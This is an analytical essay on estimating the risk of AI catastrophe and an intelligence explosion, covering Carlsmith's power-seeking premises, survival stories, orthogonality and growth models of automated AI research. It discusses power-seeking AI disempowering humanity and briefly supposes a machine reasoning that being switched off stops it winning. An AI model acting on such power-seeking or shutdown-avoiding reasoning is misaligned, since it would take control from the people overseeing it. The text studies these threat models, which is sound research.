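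The devil's deals therefore give little reason to doubt that a 1% or 10% risk should be taken seriously. Suppose someone thinks that an intelligence explosion has a 10% chance of happening and that one in ten such explosions would kill everyone. The risk by that route is 1%, a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and the expected loss is 80 million people now alive. She can conclude that governments should look for ways to reduce the risk without counting digital civilisations that might one day live among the stars. If she thought the risk was 10^-10, the expected loss would be less than one person now alive, and her conclusion would depend on how much weight she gave to a minute chance of losing an enormous future.

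## One chain or many paths: breaking the intelligence explosion argument into steps

Anyone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance should be able to explain where the figure comes from. People often get such figures by breaking an argument into steps, estimating how likely each step is, and multiplying. The answer depends heavily on how they choose the steps and whether they account for some steps making others more likely.

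### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965 in a few sentences, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote. It goes roughly like this:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
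4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. There is therefore an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The doubtful parts are step 1, which Good takes as his starting point, and the words "and so on" in step 4. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but progress could slow down instead if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before. Researchers have since tried to model this possibility.

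Good thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument implies a catastrophe only if one adds that the machine won't be docile and that nobody will be able to stop it from doing enormous harm.

### Mary at the supermarket

In 2011 people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated whether an intelligence explosion is conjunctive or disjunctive. A conjunctive event needs several things all to be true, while a disjunctive event needs only one of several. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, which warned about superintelligent machines, called an explosion disjunctive and compared it to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many paths.

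A critic answered them in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* with an example about Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. Since any one of these is enough, the purchase sounds likely. But she also needs money, and the supermarket has to be open.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mary is hungry, a 40% chance that she is thirsty, and a 5% chance that she needs a coffee machine. If these are independent, the chance that she needs at least one thing is about 72%. If there is also a 95% chance that she has money and a 90% chance that the shop is open, the chance that she buys something is about 61%. Adding more needs to the list raises this figure, but never above 86%, the chance that she has money and the shop is open.

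The critic concluded that "a prediction is only at most as probable as its basic requirements". The Singularity Institute had listed many ways in which a self-improving AI could turn out badly, but all of them required somebody to build one first. He was right that a long list of routes can distract people from a requirement that every route shares.

His next argument was weaker. He thought that precise definitions of "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" would reveal many more requirements, each of which would make the prediction less likely to come true. But Mary's purchase also requires the supermarket to have a floor, and pointing this out doesn't make her less likely to buy anything. A newly listed requirement should lower an estimate only if whoever made it had overlooked that requirement.

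One reply was that any such claim can be written as either a conjunction or a disjunction. "Mary has money, and she is hungry or thirsty" means the same as "Mary has money and is hungry, or she has money and is thirsty". Calling an explosion conjunctive or disjunctive therefore doesn't show how likely it is. Another participant said that if the critic thought there was only a 5% chance that a smarter-than-human AI would improve itself repeatedly, he should state that probability instead of objecting to speculation in general. A third pointed out that the critic hadn't said which requirements an explosion has.

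These are good replies, though they apply equally to the Singularity Institute, whose supporters hadn't shown that their many paths added up to a high probability. The critic thought that arguments of this kind justified more research, but little beyond that.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did roughly what the replies had asked for. He lists six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives a probability for each. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

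The table shows his figures beside those of a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith reports their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that point.

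| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
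| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone released a system. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina caused, but still very far from the loss of all human power.

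In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Moderate increases across several premises are enough to produce a change of that size. If the first five figures rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the total would double. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions an intelligence explosion, and he says he focuses less on very rapid progress than some earlier writers did. His argument describes another route to the same catastrophe, so a reader who is certain that no explosion will happen can still accept it.

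Carlsmith's first two premises also look much more likely now than they did in 2021. AI systems have proved famous conjectures and broken into another company's computers, and companies are competing to sell AI agents. If we set both premises to 100% and keep his estimates for the other four, the overall probability rises to about 10%. Keeping those estimates may be too optimistic, because he allowed nearly 50 years for progress on safety, and there is less time if the systems arrive early.

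Such a table is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and their running total after premise 3 is twice his. They mostly have doubts about what happens once people have built dangerous systems. So although their final figure is low, "that technology is improbable" would be a poor summary of their view. Carlsmith regards much of the disagreement about premise 6 as philosophical, since it concerns whether a future run by such machines would be bad.

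Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, disagrees in the other direction. He used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, which concern when the technology will arrive, how hard it is to build safe systems, and whether unsafe ones would disempower humanity. Carlsmith's figures for these are 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's total. The first premise accounts for a factor of only 1.3, the second for 2.7, and the third for nearly 5. Two people with such different totals could therefore save time by leaving aside when the technology will arrive.

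### When steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to at most about 1.6%.

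By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was unreasonable in 2015, because improbable things sometimes happen. But a candidate who has passed four stages probably has more support than people thought, so he is more likely to pass the fifth.

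An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate has strong hidden support, in which case he has a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise he has a 10% chance at each. Before the contest begins, his chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, and someone who treats the six stages as independent will get 1.6%. The correct figure is:

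0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = about 27%

Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The candidate has a 50% chance at the first stage, 82% at the second if he passes the first, 89% at the third if he passes both, and about 90% at each later stage if he passes all those before it. Ignoring the connection between the stages makes the estimate 17 times too low.

Carlsmith's premises may be connected in a similar way. If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones, then researchers probably understand AI less well than he expects, which would also make a disaster harder to correct. His method allows for this because he asks for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, but his estimates may not account for it fully.

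A connection between steps can also make a chain less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident and a 50% chance that governments pass no new safety laws. Treating these as independent gives a 25% chance of an accident with no new laws. But if an accident would frighten governments enough to lower the chance of no new laws to 20%, the correct figure is 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

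Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses Silver's forecast as his main example of a general error. People list stages that an event supposedly has to go through, give each a probability, multiply, and get a very small number. He thinks they go wrong in three ways:

- They don't suppose firmly enough that the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then.
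- They overlook other routes, so some of the stages aren't really necessary. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If nobody is willing to go above 80%, then 20 stages bring the total down to about 1%, even if every stage is almost certain.

A sceptic who wants a low number will also be tempted to add stages. Yudkowsky recommends never using the method at all.

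That goes too far. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people at death, would let future technology scan him and bring him back as a computer simulation. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough. He admits that his first version included so many "other" ways to fail that they alone had a 75% chance of stopping it.

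Kaufman adds that two examples can't show whether a method usually fails, and that businesses use this one successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, made a similar point in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, saying that the best forecasters in the project broke questions into steps all the time.

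A very low total probability is sometimes correct, too. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the habit of giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance, and notes that 20 coins will all land heads less than once in a million tries. But steps in AI development mostly aren't independent, as coin tosses are. A reader also replied that there are several disaster stories about AI, and that a few small probabilities can add up to one worth noticing.

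### Evidence for both errors

The opposite mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85% of their participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The combination can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

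Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a different group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its question required two events instead of one. The invasion made the story easier to believe. A detailed story about how AI takes over the world may likewise seem more probable than the bare claim that it will.

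The Singularity Institute's supporters cited Tversky and Kahneman for the claim that people underestimate the probability of disjunctive events, which can happen in any of several ways. In the experiment behind this claim, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet with an even chance. They preferred the even chance to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The chance of winning is 48% for seven reds in a row and 52% for at least one red in seven tries, so people overestimated the first and underestimated the second.

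These results are compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that people make chains look too improbable. The participants in these experiments judged the whole chain at once, whereas he is talking about people who rate each link and then multiply. The same person could make both mistakes about the same argument.

There is less direct evidence that multiplying produces totals that are too low. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median when they estimated the whole argument directly was 1%, five times as high, as Yudkowsky would expect. However, the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 20%, and a third gives them 20% and 20%. Their totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median total is 20%. But the median for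 each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%, a fifth as much.

Carlsmith tested himself by rewriting his six premises as three, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. Estimating the total both ways is still sensible. If the two answers differ widely, at least one must be wrong, and looking for the reason may reveal a missing route or a connection between steps.

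### Survival stories

Most of these arguments list what has to happen for humanity to be destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list what could save it instead. They start from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these must be false, and they describe four main ways in which that could happen:

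- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each possibly biased. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The table shows some of the cases they consider, with the chance that each story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

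| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of only about three. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. For the risk to be no higher than 5%, someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must also see at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds.

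These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and their definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The long period especially weakens the oversight story. If oversight had a one in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a thousand years.

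An intelligence explosion plays only a small part in Cappelen and colleagues' argument. They mention it as one reason to doubt a technical plateau, but add that millions of AI systems no smarter than people could also be dangerous if they ran the economy and controlled weapons.

The reversal doesn't change the mathematics. Destruction is still a chain that needs four failures together, and someone who gave ten survival stories a 50% chance each would get a risk of only 0.1%. Carlsmith's appendix reverses his own argument in the same way, with a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, a 20% chance that nobody has much reason to, and so on, and his total stays the same. But the reversal changes who has to explain themselves. Someone who could dismiss a story about destruction by pointing out its weak steps must now choose a survival story and say what will save humanity and how reliable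 it is.

Leonard Dung argued that the list leaves out ways to survive, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. For example, if there were many superintelligent systems, the friendly ones might restrain the others. If some missing story had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and would add a fifth story, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The friend might stay away for a reason nobody thought of, but the reason is usually illness or a babysitter who cancelled.

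Rory Svarc defends alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, whereas people may be unable to deter a much more powerful machine. This reply is more convincing for a superintelligence than for their own scenario of millions of human-level systems, which people might be able to deter.

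Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests the risk could be higher than the four stories imply. She compares AI to the banking system before a financial crisis, which grew more fragile for years without any single bank causing the collapse. Widespread use of AI systems with limited ability might similarly weaken society, so a technical plateau might not prevent catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a world in which weak AI slowly wipes out humanity doesn't count as a plateau by their definition. That keeps their formula correct but makes a plateau harder to achieve, so readers who had counted on AI remaining fairly weak should give that story a lower probability than they first did.

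### Two meanings of "intelligence"

All these calculations assume that the steps fit together. Müller and Cannon doubt this about the usual argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

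Philosophers call the second premise the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but they think "intelligence" then means something different in each. The argument would fail in the same way as this one: feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. In the second premise it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody else has set. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence and could be built to win or to lose, but it threatens no one because it calculates only what happens on the board.

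Defenders of the argument imagine a chess machine that realises it would win more often if it had more computers, or if its opponents were dead. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine can also consider what matters besides its task. They ask why it would work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, but never that some things are more important than winning. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

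This is a good objection to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as proof that a superintelligence would be dangerous. But a system that can reconsider a goal won't necessarily give it up. Carlsmith's example is a machine built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win just because it became cleverer. He also points out that intelligent people have committed many atrocities, though they could presumably reflect on what they were doing.

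A warning requires only a serious chance that a very capable machine would have harmful goals and keep them, not the strong claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people build a superintelligence they can't control. If half of such machines would have goals that lead to catastrophe, the risk is 15%. If four in five of those would abandon their goals after reflecting on them, the risk falls to 3%. Müller and Cannon's objection could therefore greatly lower the estimated risk without eliminating it.

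The objection also doesn't affect Good's argument, because a machine can design better machines whether or not it ever questions its goals. The objection is about what would happen after an intelligence explosion, not whether there will be one. Müller and Cannon accept that they may be wrong, and say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

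## Models of a software intelligence explosion: estimating the antecedent

I. J. Good expected that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Better AI can do more research, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Economists have long studied this problem in other technologies, and several researchers have recently used the economists' equations to estimate which effect is stronger in AI.

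Most of these models describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves while the stock of chips stays the same. A company can use a better program at once, but a new chip factory takes years to build. If better software is enough for an explosion, it could happen before new factories are built.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, but AI could add the equivalent of about 20 million, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and the estimate divides this by the 500,000 or so tokens that AI systems used in tests on research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. It assumes that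 an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than present systems, which may be too optimistic.

To find out whether the loop would speed up, they use an equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement in A = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is research labour, and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, if total research doubles, software quality doubles r times.

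Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good, which provides more than enough extra labour for the next doubling. If r is 0.5, doubling the research makes the software only 1.4 times as good, so the next doubling takes longer. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, continues at the same rate when it is 1, and fades when it is below 1.

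Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1, so the data in those two fields are compatible with progress that fades.

The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. The table shows what this would mean if software's first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace. For comparison, the top row swaps the values of λ and β.

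| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 39 months | 12.6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 6 or 7 weeks | about 2 weeks | 1.4 years |

In the bottom row, progress reaches more than ten times its present pace within about a year and a half. This assumes that AI has already automated all of the research, that r doesn't fall, and that nothing else slows progress.

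The speed depends on λ and β separately, and a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, there would still be an explosion, but progress would take about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

The estimates of r have more serious problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting paper authors, which is a rough measure. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period they studied, so some of the progress they credited to research may have depended on the extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including these would raise r.

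### Capability and efficiency

Another difficulty is that the standard equation treats a very good researcher as equivalent to some number of poor ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it therefore implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

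Tadepalli avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. His growth equation has the same form as before:

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the level of AI technology, δ (delta) is a constant, and R is the research that people and AI produce together. R depends on three further quantities:

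- η (eta) is how fast efficiency rises as the technology improves. If A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η%.
- μ (mu) is how fast the work that only people can do shrinks. If A rises by 1%, the share of such tasks falls by μ%.
- σ (sigma) is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At zero, it can't make up for it at all.

With the number of human researchers and the stock of computers fixed, he proves that an explosion happens if and only if both of these conditions hold:

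- efficiency: λ × η > β
- capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The efficiency condition requires each advance to increase the supply of AI labour by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The capability condition requires that the tasks only people can do also disappear fast enough. They can disappear more slowly if σ is high, because extra work on other tasks then partly substitutes for them.

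The table shows why efficiency alone isn't enough. It gives the most that research could speed up, compared with people working alone, if AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks. The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest speed-up if no task can make up for another | Largest speed-up if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
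| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

These limits are not forecasts. If AI stopped learning new tasks, research would approach the limit and then slow as ideas became harder to find.

Capability alone fails for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If its AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same 1,000 AI workers over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the company can never do more research than 2,000 people could, and each new idea takes more work to find.

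### What the data give

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In the logarithmic units he uses, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed to keep progress steady.

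The figure of 0.92 combines four studies that disagree widely. The one closest to what he wants to measure, which gets half the weight, finds that the computing power needed to run an AI at a fixed standard on science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. That study alone would put the returns at 1.36. Another study retrained old AI designs and found that nearly all the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on training at ever larger scale. Improvements that worked at any scale produced only a 2.6-fold gain, which alone would put the returns at about 0.1. The dependence on scale matters a great deal if the stock of chips is fixed.

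For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

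That last step relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the 60% to about 30% and the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, so the central estimate is much less secure than it looks.

To allow for all these doubts, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible.

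| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Only the efficiency condition failed in 37% of draws, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in another 7%. None of the draws with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth of its range produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

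### Why 49% of draws is not a 49% chance

Tadepalli warns that the share of draws "is not the probability" of an explosion. The share depends on the ranges he chose, and other reasonable choices would change it. If he had used only the study closest to what he wanted to measure, the efficiency condition would have held in about three-quarters of the draws instead of 56%.

The equations also leave out some of the computing power that research needs. They include what a company uses to run its AI researchers, but not what those researchers would need to test their ideas and train new models. A shortage of computing power for that work could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In this model, AI never automates all of research, and an AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue counts only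 as more efficient.

The model's definition of an explosion is also broad, since it includes any acceleration that never stops. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, the efficiency returns stay at 1.07, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency would then take only about 4% less time than the one before. Starting from the present pace, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast. That would require about 50 doublings, and efficiency would probably reach physical limits long before then. Some of the 49% therefore consists of explosions too slow to fit years of progress into months.

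As with the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, people should also allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. A reader who thinks the model is as likely to be useless as sound, and who would give an intelligence explosion a 10% chance without it, should end up at about 30%.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad published a well-known case against the singularity hypothesis in 2024. He took the hypothesis to be that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any person. He thought such a strong claim needed strong evidence, and that its supporters hadn't provided it. He also gave several reasons to expect progress to slow down.

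One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is a good reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the newer models include it as β. Chip companies also had to recruit and train their extra researchers, while improvements in AI would themselves enlarge the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

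Thorstad also argued that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. For example, chess programs' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line while computers improved exponentially. But in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that chess's Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a straight-line rise in ratings means an exponential rise in those odds.

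Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the chess record can't show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better AI does. Estimates of r are meant to measure this, but they vary by field. Tadepalli lists a central estimate of 1.89 for language models and 0.83 for chess programs. If AI research as a whole resembled computer chess, Thorstad would be right that progress fades.

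### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If research needs several ingredients and one of them can't grow, the others soon stop helping.

Computing power for experiments is the most worrying of these ingredients. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. They found that extra researchers could do so quite easily when the analysis counted all the computing power used for research, but not at all when it assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Under that assumption, an explosion in software alone looks impossible. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion.

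Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, which counts against the pessimistic version. But a trick that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed and more data are needed, which seems fair.

Training data may also run short, because the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. The same method suits much AI research, because a program can test whether a change makes training faster. It works less well in biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI superhuman at AI research but much less capable elsewhere.

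Some research tasks may resist automation for years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts implied. If he is right, Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns is too high. The actual returns could still be high enough for an explosion, since they would have to be about 70% below the central estimate to prevent one.

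Training runs also cause delays, because the largest can take three months or more. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to cross the gap before the next increase. AI improves in much longer steps. He calls the length of a step the generation time, and proves that progress can't become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

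This rules out infinite progress in a finite time, which some people mean by "singularity" but hardly anyone literally expects. It doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) also finds that any fixed delay prevents infinite progress, but that growth can still become faster than exponential when r is above 1. Suppose each generation of AI is 50% better than the last. AI becomes about five times as good in a year if a new generation arrives every three months, and about 130 times as good if one arrives every month.

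In one course Ord thinks likely, progress speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, then settles at a new, much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off. Thorstad's point that physics limits growth has the same weakness as Floridi's S-curves, because the limit may lie far above human ability. Nine doublings would make progress ten times as fast and the software about 500 times as good. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on present chips.

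### How much of the research AI already does

AI now does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent to over 80%. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

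These figures show that the first half of the loop exists, but they don't measure r. OpenAI found that by mid-August its AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. As Li and colleagues point out, running time isn't the same as useful research, and OpenAI's computing power was also growing.

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That figure is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR estimates that about 80%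 of the acceleration could be due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. In quick polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

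The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the same one-off gain reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR saw internal data that the blogger didn't, but METR accepts in its report that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

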